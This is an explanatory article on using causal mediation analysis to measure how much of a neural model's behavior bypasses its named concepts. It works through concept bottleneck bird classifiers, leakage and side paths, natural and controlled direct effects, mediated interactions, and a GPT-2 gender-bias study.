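# Estimating How Much of a Neural Model's Behavior Bypasses Its Named Concepts

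## What does it mean for a model to bypass its concepts?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a species, by computing many internal numbers, most of which have no agreed meaning. A concept layer is a set of internal values that each stand for something with a human name, such as "has crest" or "bone spur". People use these values to explain the output. Some models are built with a concept layer, while for others researchers fit one to the finished network. The explanation is only as good as the connection between the named values and the output. A model bypasses its concepts to the extent that changes in the input affect the output without going through the named values.

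Mediation analysis can estimate how much of a model's behavior bypasses its named concepts. Epidemiologists and economists use it to split an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not.

### A bird classifier

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built what became the standard example. They used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The first part of the model, g, takes a photograph x and predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and beak shape. The second part, f, receives only those 112 values and predicts the species, so the output is f(g(x)). For birds, f is a single linear layer, which scores each species with a weighted sum of the attribute values. The best version got about 3% of the attributes and 20% of the species wrong. An ordinary network with no concept layer got 17.5% of the species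 wrong, so the concept layer reduced accuracy only slightly.

Models of this design are called concept bottleneck models. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey more than 100 papers on them and list three attractions. Users can read an explanation off the concept values, and they can correct a wrong value by hand to get a new output without retraining. When the model errs, developers can tell whether it detected the concepts badly or drew the wrong conclusion from good ones. All three depend on the assumption that the photograph adds nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known.

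### Accurate concepts that the output does not use

Concept accuracy does not test whether a model's prediction depends on the concepts it reports. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that reports "has red plumage" on every photograph of a cardinal, while its prediction depends on "has crest". The bird is red, so the explanation looks right, but removing "has red plumage" from the concept layer would not change the prediction.

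In one test of how far this happens, they also used a concept bottleneck model that predicted 97.7% of the bird attributes correctly. For each test photograph, they set one attribute at a time to "absent" and recorded how far the species output moved. Setting an already absent attribute to "absent" should produce no movement, yet the attributes labeled absent accounted for 58.4% of the total movement. The output therefore depended heavily on values that a person reading the explanation would skip, although no single absent attribute necessarily dominated, because many small movements can add up over 112 attributes.

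An autopilot for formation flying gave a similar result. It had four concepts (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive), two of which apply at any moment, and it detected them with over 91% accuracy. Rountree and colleagues swapped concept values between similar flight situations and measured the effect on the pitch and roll commands. The two concepts that applied accounted for 50% of the effect, the same share they would have if all four concepts mattered equally.

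On the bird data, a model can be accurate about attributes it hardly uses partly because of how the attributes were labeled. Koh and colleagues assigned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (CUB is the bird dataset), point out that a model can then reach 100% concept accuracy by recognizing the species from any cue and looking up its attributes. They compared the shared labels with the original photo-by-photo annotations and found agreement on only about 82% of the image–attribute pairs. A model that reported just what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82%, whereas the bottleneck model they tested scored about 95%. The photo-by-photo annotations contain errors too, since a single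 crowd worker labeled each image, but agreement barely rose when the researchers kept only the annotations that workers had marked as certain.

The same gap appears in models without a built-in concept layer. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a variable from a network's internal activations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) used probes to recover three variables from models that process nested brackets: the nesting depth, a distance, and which open bracket is on top of the stack. Deleting the directions that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the link that carried the top of the stack destroyed it. Conversely, in the object-counting image models of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), replacing some middle-layer activations flipped the predicted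 count, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

### Input, concepts and output as a diagram

The model can be drawn as a diagram with points for the input, the concept values and the output. One arrow runs from the input to the concepts and another from the concepts to the output. A third arrow runs directly from the input to the output and represents every route that bypasses the named concepts.

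In mediation analysis terms, the exposure is the change to the input, from a baseline a' to a changed input a. The mediator, M, is the set of concept values, and the outcome is the model's output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to neural networks in general. Its mediators include single neurons, whole layers and directions in activation space, most of which have no human name. Here the mediator has to be the named concept values, because the question is how much of the model's behavior they explain.

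A model's design determines which arrows it has. A strict bottleneck has no arc. A multi-task model, which predicts attributes and species side by side from the same photograph, has the arc but no arrow from concepts to output. Koh and colleagues note that editing such a model's concepts does not change its prediction. Other models have all three arrows, and the size of their arc is an open question.

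The direct effect measures this bypass as the change in output when the input changes but the concept values are held fixed. Suppose a model scores "cardinal" as 2 × crest + 3 × s, where crest is the value of a named concept and s is an unnamed number that the model computes from the photograph. Both are 0 for a photograph of a sparrow and 1 for a photograph of a cardinal, so replacing the sparrow photograph with the cardinal one raises the score by 5. If crest is held at 0 during the swap, the score still rises by 3, so three fifths of the response bypasses the concept.

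### Three routes around the names

The s in that formula is a side path, a route from input to output that the designers built alongside the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a model that predicts "cat" because it has detected whiskers and a tail. Those concepts may not be enough to identify a cat, so designers add neurons with no assigned meaning, which raises accuracy. In the extreme case, those neurons encode the answer "cat" and the model ignores the whiskers and tail. Measuring the direct effect detects this route, because the side path still responds to the input when the concepts are held fixed.

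Concept values can leak information beyond the concept they name. Cardinals and blue jays both have crests, but a strict bottleneck might give "has crest" a value of 0.95 for cardinals and 0.75 for blue jays, and its second part might learn to tell the species apart by that difference. Replacing a photograph of a blue jay with one of a cardinal would then change the output, even though both birds have crests. If the value were held at 0.75 during the replacement, the output would not change, so the direct effect is zero and the analysis attributes the whole change to the crest.

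Leakage is possible because training requires each value to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information as well, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. In the worst case, one value could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective. Leakage also occurs in practice. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found models with a single concept that predicted the target better than the true value of that concept allows.

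**Relevant concepts missing from the list.** Suppose two species differ only in tail shape, and the list has no entry for it. In a strict bottleneck, according to Knab and colleagues, the information is either lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks through the values of the named concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) explains that designers usually add a side path to avoid both outcomes. A direct effect reflects information that takes the side path, but not information that leaks into a named concept's value. If the information is lost, the model makes errors without bypassing its concepts.

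The list of bird attributes seems incomplete. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the attribute annotations for each photo, the best one identified 37.5% of the species correctly, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%. Some of the difference is probably noise in the annotations, and some may be real differences in visual evidence that a yes-or-no label cannot express. But the gap is more than 30 points, so much of it could come from information that the names do not cover.

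A direct effect of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because every strict bottleneck has one by construction, including the bird model with 58.4% of its effect on absent attributes.

### The model's use of a concept and the concept's role in the world

These effects all occur inside a model. Koh and colleagues distinguish them from causal claims about reality with an example from grading arthritis in knee x-rays. If swelling accompanies severe arthritis but does not cause it, a model can still use swelling to predict the grade, and editing the model's swelling value will change its prediction. But inducing swelling in an actual knee would not give the patient arthritis, so a large effect through "swelling" can be a correct finding about the model and still be wrong to use as medical advice.

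Crests distinguish cardinals from sparrows, but that isn't evidence that a given classifier uses crests to tell them apart.

Mediation analysis also doesn't check whether a value tracks the concept it is named after. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept from a small patch of a bird photograph, so they could see where the evidence came from. When all photographs of a species had the same concept labels, the scores for body, wing and tail attributes came mostly from patches on the head, because the head is the best clue to the species. A mediation analysis of such a model could correctly show that "wing pattern" carries a large share of the effect, even though its value came mostly from the bird's head.

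### Concepts in language models

Most language models are transformers, which by default have a path around the named concepts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a running sum of the input embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its result back to it. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Named concepts at one layer therefore capture only part of what travels on to the output, unless the designers deliberately block the rest.

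Sparse autoencoders are the common tool for models that come without named concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate a frozen model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers label the features afterwards, for example by looking at the inputs that activate each one most, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. Any part of the activations that the sum leaves out has no label.

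Labeled features can fail in the same way as bird attributes. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested two small Gemma models on eight multiple-choice datasets and found features on each that predict when the models will answer wrong. Changing the selected features shifted the models' preferences between answers more than changing random ones did, but it rarely flipped an answer. The direction of the shift was also unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

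### Why the size of the bypass matters

An auditor who inspects concept values needs to know how much of the model's behavior that inspection covers. If 5% of the response bypasses the concepts, they are a reasonable summary of why the output changed. If 60% does, an auditor could find nothing wrong with any concept and still miss most of what the model does. Saralajew and colleagues demonstrate this bypass in a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector alongside its score and predicts a bird's species from the vectors. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the species prediction flipped in 19.4% of cases, but the concept score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1.

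The bypass limits what a person can change by correcting concepts by hand. In the cardinal formula, suppose the model mistakes a sparrow for a cardinal, with both crest and s at 1. Setting the crest to 0 removes 2 points from the score and leaves the other 3. The same happens in the model from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), where a correction updates the path from concepts to output, but the side path keeps its predicted value. Leakage causes a different problem, because editing a value that carries extra information also changes that information, whether or not the person intends it.

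Debot and Marra found that penalizing a model during training for relying on its side path made later corrections more effective. They also warn that effective corrections don't prove the bypass is small. A model can respond well to its concepts and still keep much of the information it needs for the task in the side path, so researchers have to measure the bypass separately.

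## How are direct and indirect effects defined and computed?

To measure how much of a response bypasses the concepts, researchers need two inputs and a way to set the concept values separately from the input. Here, a is the cardinal photograph and a' is the sparrow photograph. M(a') is the set of concept values that the model computes from the sparrow photograph, and Y(a, m) is the output when the model receives the cardinal photograph but its concepts are set to the values m. Y(a, M(a')) is then the output for the cardinal photograph with the sparrow's concept values.

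The distinction between direct and indirect effects comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate the direct effect of an exposure on disease from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, built on their work to define both effects for models of any form, whereas earlier path analysis assumed linear effects.

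### Four runs of a bird classifier

Suppose a bird classifier has both a concept layer and a side path, and its output is the probability of "cardinal". Two photographs and two sets of concept values allow four runs:

| Photograph | Concept values from | Notation | Probability of "cardinal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | sparrow | Y(a', M(a')) | 0.10 |
| cardinal | sparrow | Y(a, M(a')) | 0.30 |
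| sparrow | cardinal | Y(a', M(a)) | 0.40 |
| cardinal | cardinal | Y(a, M(a)) | 0.90 |

The effects are differences between these runs:

- Total effect: Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80
- Natural direct effect: Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a')) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20
- Total indirect effect: Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

The natural direct effect is the bypass, measured with the concepts held at the sparrow's values. The total indirect effect is the rest of the total effect. It is how much the probability falls, here 0.60, when someone keeps the cardinal photograph but changes the concept values back to the sparrow's. The two effects always add up to the total effect because Y(a, M(a')) is added in one and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that this requires no assumption about the form of the model.

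The run with the sparrow photograph and the cardinal's concepts, which this calculation doesn't use, gives the pure indirect effect, 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. That effect belongs to a second way of splitting the same total. The literature uses "natural indirect effect" for both the 0.30 and the 0.60. Pearl uses it for the 0.30, as does *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024), while *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) uses it for the 0.60. The name alone doesn't identify which quantity a paper measured, and in this example the two differ by a factor of two.

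### Holding the concepts at a chosen value

The controlled direct effect, Y(a, m) − Y(a', m), also measures the effect of changing the input while the concepts stay fixed, but the researcher picks their value, m. For example, an auditor might set every attribute to "absent" and then swap the photographs.

Pearl explains the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin may change how well the drug works. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug they take no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. But if a doctor gives them aspirin whether or not they take the drug, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect at that dose of aspirin is not zero.

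A side path can behave like this drug. If it affects the output only when "has crest" is on, holding the crest at the sparrow's value hides the path completely. Imai (2021), in *Causal Mechanisms*, points out that if a mediator fully explains an effect, the controlled direct effect is zero at every value of m. A single nonzero result therefore shows that there is a bypass, even if the effect is zero at other values.

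In an additive model, the choice of m doesn't change the direct effect. With the earlier score of 2 × crest + 3 × s, swapping the photographs adds 3 points through s whatever the crest value is.

The natural direct effect is usually the better summary of a bypass, because it uses concept values that the model itself produced and because subtracting it from the total effect gives the indirect effect. The controlled direct effect has no corresponding indirect effect. Holding the concepts constant can block the path through them, but the direct path has no variable that can be held constant in the same way.

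### Why medicine can't observe what a network can compute

For a patient, Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome of taking the drug together with the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without the drug. Nobody can observe that amount once the patient has taken the drug. Naimi et al. (2014) use the term "cross-world" for counterfactuals like this, which combine situations that never occur together. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, which gives each participant both treatments in turn, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

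A network has no such difficulty. Researchers run it on the sparrow photograph and store the concept values. Then they run it on the cardinal photograph and replace the concept values it computes with the stored ones. The second run is otherwise an ordinary forward pass, a single calculation from input to output. The weights stay the same, so the first run doesn't change how the network processes the second photograph, whereas a first treatment might change how a patient responds to a second. If the model uses random numbers, both runs need the same ones.

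### The procedure

1. Choose pairs of inputs, each with a baseline a' and a changed input a.
2. Run the model on both inputs and record the outputs and the concept values. The outputs are Y(a', M(a')) and Y(a, M(a)).
3. Run the model on a again, overwriting its concept values with M(a'). The output is Y(a, M(a')).
4. Subtract to get the total, natural direct and total indirect effects for this pair.
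5. Average each effect over all pairs, and keep the results for the individual pairs.
6. Draw a new set of pairs at random from the old one, with replacement and of the same size, and recompute the averages. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval.

A useful check is to run the model on input a while overwriting its concepts with their own values, M(a). The output should not change. If it does, the overwriting itself disturbs the model, and the effects will include that disturbance.

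An effect is always defined for a particular change in the input, such as replacing a photograph of a sparrow with one of a cardinal. The two birds differ in color, shape, posture and often background, so a direct effect between them could come from any of these. Removing only the crest from a cardinal photograph gives a result that is easier to interpret but provides much less information about the other attributes. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses similar interventions on language models that read code, warns that results depend on the choice of prompts, the contrast between them and the output measure.

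The choice of **output measure** can greatly change the result. Many researchers use logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference between the logits of two answers is the log-odds between them. For instance, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measures the log-odds of "terrible" over "great" after a movie review, averaged over 100 test pairs.

In the bird example, the log-odds of "cardinal" in the four runs are −2.20, −0.85, −0.41 and 2.20, in the order of the table. The total effect becomes 4.39 and the natural direct effect 1.35, so 31% of the response bypasses the concepts instead of 25%. We can also measure effects as the proportional change in the odds, which are the probability of "cardinal" divided by the probability of all other answers. The odds rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, so the total effect is 80. The natural direct effect is then 2.86, and less than 4%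 of the response bypasses the concepts.

All three figures describe the same four runs. Probabilities are closest to what a user sees, but a probability near 0 can't fall much further, and one near 1 can't rise much further. Log-odds don't have that limit, and proportional changes give the most weight to whichever step ends at the highest odds. A statement such as "4% bypasses the concepts" means little without the measure used, which researchers should choose before they see the results.

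*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) criticizes reporting single numbers from methods of this kind, even though the numbers depend on finite data and particular settings. Resampling pairs gives an interval that shows how much the estimate depends on which inputs were in the test set. If many pairs share a sentence template or a photograph, researchers should resample whole groups, because pairs within a group are not independent.

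Resampling does not show how much the results would change if the model were retrained, so Rountree and colleagues trained each of their models ten times. In one flight situation, their own autopilot model had two active concepts that together carried 94.8% of the effect, with an interval of ±2.1 points. One of them, lead pursuit, carried 62.8%, with an interval of ±16.1 points. Retraining evidently shifted a good deal of the effect between the two concepts while their sum hardly changed.

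### Overwriting a concept that is only a direction

In a concept bottleneck model, each concept has its own number, so overwriting it is simple. In a language model, a concept is more often a direction in an activation, which is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers that also encodes many other things. Replacing the whole activation would change the named and unnamed information together, so we could not separate their effects.

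Suppose the concept's direction is a vector u of length 1. The concept's value in an activation h is the dot product u·h, which measures how far h extends along u. To give the changed input's activation h(a) the concept's value from the baseline input a', researchers add (u·h(a') − u·h(a)) × u to h(a). This changes only the component of h(a) along u. For example, if u = (1, 0), h(a) = (4, 7) and h(a') = (1, 5), the new activation is (1, 7).

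Several concepts need more care because their directions may overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6, moving the activation by 1 along one of them also raises the other concept's value by 0.6. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) solves this by replacing all the directions together. The concept directions form the columns of a matrix B, and P = BB⁺ projects an activation onto the space they span. B⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which works even if the directions overlap or some of them are redundant. The new activation is

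P h(a') + (I − P) h(a),

where I is the identity matrix. The first term supplies the concept values from the baseline input, and the second keeps the rest of the changed input's activation. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) uses the same formula with a learned set of directions.

Changing one of several overlapping concepts requires choosing whether its value is its weight in a sum of concept directions or the activation's dot product with its direction. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) treats the part of the activation inside the concept space as a weighted sum of the concept directions. It changes one weight, keeps the others fixed and adds back the part outside the space. The dot products with the other directions may still change, in which case a probe that reads them would register a side effect. When all the concepts are replaced at once, the choice doesn't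 matter, because the weights and the dot products both take their baseline values.

With this kind of intervention, the bypass includes everything outside the chosen directions. Dobriban makes this explicit by writing the output as a function of the mediator, e, and of all the other components together, e⊥. If a later layer recomputes the presence of a crest from unnamed parts of the activation, for example, that counts as part of the direct effect, even though the information concerns a named concept.

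### The share mediated

The share mediated is the total indirect effect divided by the total effect, here 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%. The remaining 25% bypasses the concepts. These percentages are popular because they are easy to read and compare. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (2021), a review of health studies, found that over a third of the studies reported the share mediated.

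The share mediated is a sensible percentage only when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. Suppose the concepts raise the probability of "cardinal" by 0.40 and the side path lowers it by 0.30. The total effect is 0.10, so the share mediated is 400% and the share that bypasses the concepts is −300%. Both effects are measured correctly, but the percentages can't be read as parts of a whole.

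For example, *Intrinsic functional connectivity brain networks mediate effect of age on sociability* (2025) reports an indirect effect of −0.22 through one brain network and a direct effect of 0.03. The share mediated was 119%, with an interval from 12% to 428%. The software package *manymome* avoids such results by computing the share only when all the effects have the same sign.

When the total effect is near zero, the estimated share is unreliable even if the direct and indirect effects don't strongly oppose each other, because small errors in the total effect produce huge changes in the ratio. In the simulations of *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, which uses genetic differences to estimate effects, the estimated share was implausible when the true total effect was zero and varied widely between simulations when it was weak. The review of health studies also cites a simulation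 in which the share was unstable in samples below 500 people, and counts 21 papers that reported a share from samples that small. That threshold doesn't directly apply to neural networks, whose outputs contain no measurement error, but an average over 50 dissimilar prompts could easily be as unstable.

The share can also be large when the total effect is tiny. If swapping two photographs changes the output by 0.005, and 0.004 of that change passes through the concepts, the share is 80%, even though neither path changes the output much. It is therefore safer to report the direct and indirect effects themselves, and to add the share only when both effects have the same sign and the total effect is clearly different from zero.

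### Bypasses that cancel in the average

Effects can also cancel when averaged across inputs. For example, a side path might respond to the background of a photograph, raising the probability of "cardinal" by 0.30 in the half of the pairs where the changed photograph shows snow and lowering it by 0.30 in the half where it shows leaves. The average natural direct effect is then zero, even though the background changed every prediction. An auditor who saw only the average would conclude that the concepts explain everything.

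The average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, is 0.30, which reveals the problem. A histogram of the individual pairs also reveals it, as do separate averages for snow and leaves. However, the average sizes of the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the average size of the total effect. Average sizes measure how strongly the side path acts on a typical input, so it makes sense to report them next to the ordinary averages. On the bird photographs, Rountree and colleagues computed each attribute's share of the movement for each photograph before averaging, so movements in opposite directions on different photographs did not cancel out.

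### How mediation analysis reached language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models, using gender bias as a test case. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next word, in five sizes from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. One set of prompts combined 17 templates with 169 professions, as in "The nurse said that". The changed input replaced the profession with the gender opposite to its stereotype, so "nurse" became "man" and "doctor" became "woman".

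The output measure was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Effects were defined as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect for this prompt was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

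The average total effect over all the professions was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. It was 0.12 in a copy of the small version with random weights, so the effect came from training. These figures don't measure bias alone. A model that assigned equal probability to "he" and "she" for a nurse would still have a total effect of about 12 on this prompt, because "he" is the usual pronoun for a man.

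The mediators were neurons and attention heads, which move information from one word to another. To study the heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared two possible endings. In the small version of GPT-2, replacing the attention of 10 heads had as large an indirect effect as replacing that of all 144. Some of the other 134 heads also contributed, but many heads reduced the effect, so the contributions partly canceled. In every version except the smallest, more of the effect passed through the heads as a group than around them.

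Replacing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them. But in the small version, the effects of individual neurons added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when the researchers replaced all the neurons at once. Testing named concepts one at a time and adding up the results could therefore miss most of their combined effect, which is a good reason to overwrite the whole concept layer at once.

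The study also includes a real example of effects cancelling across inputs. For the main results on the attention heads, Vig and colleagues dropped the sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. In the smallest model, the average total effect was 0.118 across the 61 remaining sentences, but only 0.012 across all 160. We would learn very little about the model by dividing an indirect effect by a number that small.

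Repeating the analysis with other output measures produced the same broad patterns but different magnitudes. The total effect on the filtered sentences grew about ninefold from the smallest model to the largest when measured with the original ratio, but only by about a quarter with a measure based on differences between probabilities.

Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 study with popularizing causal methods for analyzing neural networks. It still influences research on bias. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends its approach to the layers of models that process images and text, and *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of probability ratio. However, the direct effects in the 2020 study measure influence that bypasses heads and neurons rather than a set of named concepts.

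Vig and colleagues measured the pure indirect effect. The pure indirect effect and the natural direct effect need not sum to the total effect, but for the attention heads they nearly did, which surprised the researchers because the model is so nonlinear. The effects don't add up this closely in general. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that the indirect effect of one component of GPT-2 can depend heavily on the state of the others.

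## What if the concepts and the bypass interact?

The four runs of the bird classifier give two estimates of how much of its response passes through the concepts. The pure indirect effect, measured with the sparrow photograph, is 0.30, or 37.5% of the total effect of 0.80. The total indirect effect, measured with the cardinal photograph, is 0.60, or 75%.

Both figures are correct. The concept values have twice as much effect when the side path carries information from the cardinal photograph instead of the sparrow photograph. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether another has also happened.

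### Deriving the mediated interaction

The natural direct effect changes only the photograph, and the pure indirect effect changes only the concepts. They add up to 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, which leaves 0.30 of the total effect unaccounted for. To write this remainder as a formula, we can give each run two letters, the first for the photograph and the second for the concept values, with C for cardinal and S for sparrow. CS, for example, is the cardinal photograph with the sparrow's concepts, Y(a, M(a')). Subtracting both effects from the total effect then gives:

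INT = (CC − SS) − (CS − SS) − (SC − SS)

Without the brackets, SS appears once with a minus sign and twice with a plus sign, so one copy remains:

INT = CC − SC − CS + SS = 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30

This is the mediated interaction, the part of the total effect that appears only when the concepts and the bypass change together. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed the resulting three-way split in 2013, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive it for the components of neural networks:

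total effect = natural direct effect + pure indirect effect + INT

In the example, 0.80 = 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30.

We can also get from the sparrow run to the cardinal run in two steps. If the concepts change first, they add 0.30 and the photograph then adds 0.50, which is the total direct effect. If the photograph changes first, it adds 0.20 and the concepts then add 0.60. In both orders, the effect of the second change includes the interaction. The share that bypasses the concepts is therefore 25% if the photograph changes first and 62.5% if the concepts change first.

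The concepts and the bypass interact when, for example, a model multiplies a concept's value by a side-path value, s. Suppose the score for "cardinal" is 2 × crest + 3 × s + 4 × crest × s, where crest and s are both 0 for the sparrow and 1 for the cardinal. The total effect of 9 consists of a natural direct effect of 3, a pure indirect effect of 2 and an interaction of 4. In *The Mediation Formula*, Pearl (2011) works out the general case, in which the exposure and the mediator have a product term. The interaction is then that term's coefficient times the change in the mediator per one-unit change in the exposure.

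### Four parts instead of three

The product term can also affect the natural direct effect. If crest were 0.25 instead of 0 for the sparrow photograph, raising s from 0 to 1 with crest held fixed would add 3 + 4 × 0.25 = 4 points. One of those points depends on the value of crest, even though that value never changes.

VanderWeele's 2014 four-way decomposition fixes a reference value, m*, for the concepts and splits the natural direct effect into a controlled direct effect at m* and a reference interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* expresses both interactions as differences between runs, so a researcher can compute them directly from a network's outputs.

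Suppose m* means that every concept is absent, and the classifier then gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.05 for the sparrow photograph and 0.15 for the cardinal photograph. If we call these two runs S0 and C0, the four parts are:

| Part | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | C0 − S0 | 0.10 |
| Reference interaction | CS − SS − C0 + S0 | 0.10 |
| Mediated interaction | CC − SC − CS + SS | 0.30 |
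| Pure indirect effect | SC − SS | 0.30 |

The controlled direct effect is the side path's effect without any contribution from the concepts. The reference interaction is the extra effect the side path has because some concepts are already present in the sparrow, such as a cone-shaped beak, which both birds have. The mediated interaction requires both the side path and a change in the concepts, while the pure indirect effect requires only the change in concepts.

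The first two parts depend on the choice of m*, but their sum is always the natural direct effect, 0.20. If m* is the sparrow's own concept values, the reference interaction is zero and the four-way split becomes the three-way one. If m* is the cardinal's values, the controlled direct effect is 0.50 and the reference interaction is −0.30. The "every concept absent" reference is easy to understand, but no real bird matches it, so the model may respond to it in ways it never would to a photograph.

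The four-way split also shows why deleting the concepts can exaggerate their role. If a researcher sets every concept to "absent" and then swaps the photographs, only 0.10 of the original 0.80 effect remains, a drop of 87.5%. This drop overstates how much of the effect passes through the concepts because it includes the reference interaction, which requires the concepts to be present but not to respond to the new photograph. The share mediated is only 75%, even if the mediated interaction counts toward the concepts.

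### Gates and substitutes

Two small models illustrate positive and negative interactions. In the first, a logical AND, the output is 1 only if both the crest and the side path indicate a cardinal. In the second, a logical OR, the output is 1 if either does.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow photograph, sparrow concepts | 0 | 0 |
| Cardinal photograph, sparrow concepts | 0 | 1 |
| Sparrow photograph, cardinal concepts | 0 | 1 |
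| Cardinal photograph, cardinal concepts | 1 | 1 |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 1 |
| Mediated interaction | 1 | −1 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |

In the AND model, the side path gates the crest, which affects the output only if the side path also indicates a cardinal. The concepts account for 0% of the response by the pure indirect effect and 100% by the total indirect effect. The formula for INT treats the two paths alike, so we could equally say that the crest gates the side path. We can't tell from the size of the interaction which description fits the model's internal workings.

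Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) describe a similar case from biology in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Clownfish are all born male, but one adult male in a group becomes female and lays eggs, which another male fertilizes. The group of males is the exposure, the female is the mediator and the offspring are the outcome. Producing offspring requires both a male and a female, so the entire effect is mediated interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example, in which a drug activates proteins and the drug and activated proteins work against a disease only together.

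A negative interaction, as in the OR model, means that the side path can substitute for the concepts. Correcting the crest value by hand doesn't change the prediction, because the side path still indicates a cardinal. An auditor who tested the concepts only on the sparrow photograph would find that they completely determine the output, and could miss that the side path can make them unnecessary.

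The meaning of an interaction's sign depends on the direction of the comparison. If we make the cardinal the baseline in the bird classifier and change it into the sparrow, the total effect is −0.80, the natural direct effect is −0.50 and the pure indirect effect is −0.60. The interaction is still +0.30, but it now offsets part of the other two effects. Changing either the photograph or the concepts alone removes most of the probability of "cardinal", so the model now looks like an OR instead of an AND. To interpret an interaction, we need to know which input was the baseline and whether the interaction has the same sign as the total effect.

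The size of the interaction also depends on whether the output is measured in probability or log-odds. The bird classifier's interaction is 37.5% of the total effect in probability but 29% in log-odds (about 1.25 out of 4.39). If the run with the cardinal photograph and the cardinal's concepts had given 0.72 instead of 0.90, the interaction would be 0.12 in probability and exactly zero in log-odds. The effects of the two paths would then add up inside the model, and the interaction in probability would come entirely from converting their sum into a probability.

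Pearl demonstrates this with a model in which a direct path of strength 0.5 and an indirect path of strength 0.25 add up to a score, and the outcome occurs when the score plus random noise passes a threshold. A standard regression analysis would put the mediated share of the effect at one third wherever the threshold lies. At one high threshold, where both paths usually have to contribute, his formulas give a share of 28% if the interaction doesn't count toward the mediator and 39% if it does. At an equally low threshold, where one path is often enough, the shares are 40% and 27%. An interaction measured on probabilities therefore doesn't prove that a model contains a gate, and repeating the calculation with log-odds is an easy way to check.

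### Which path should the interaction count toward?

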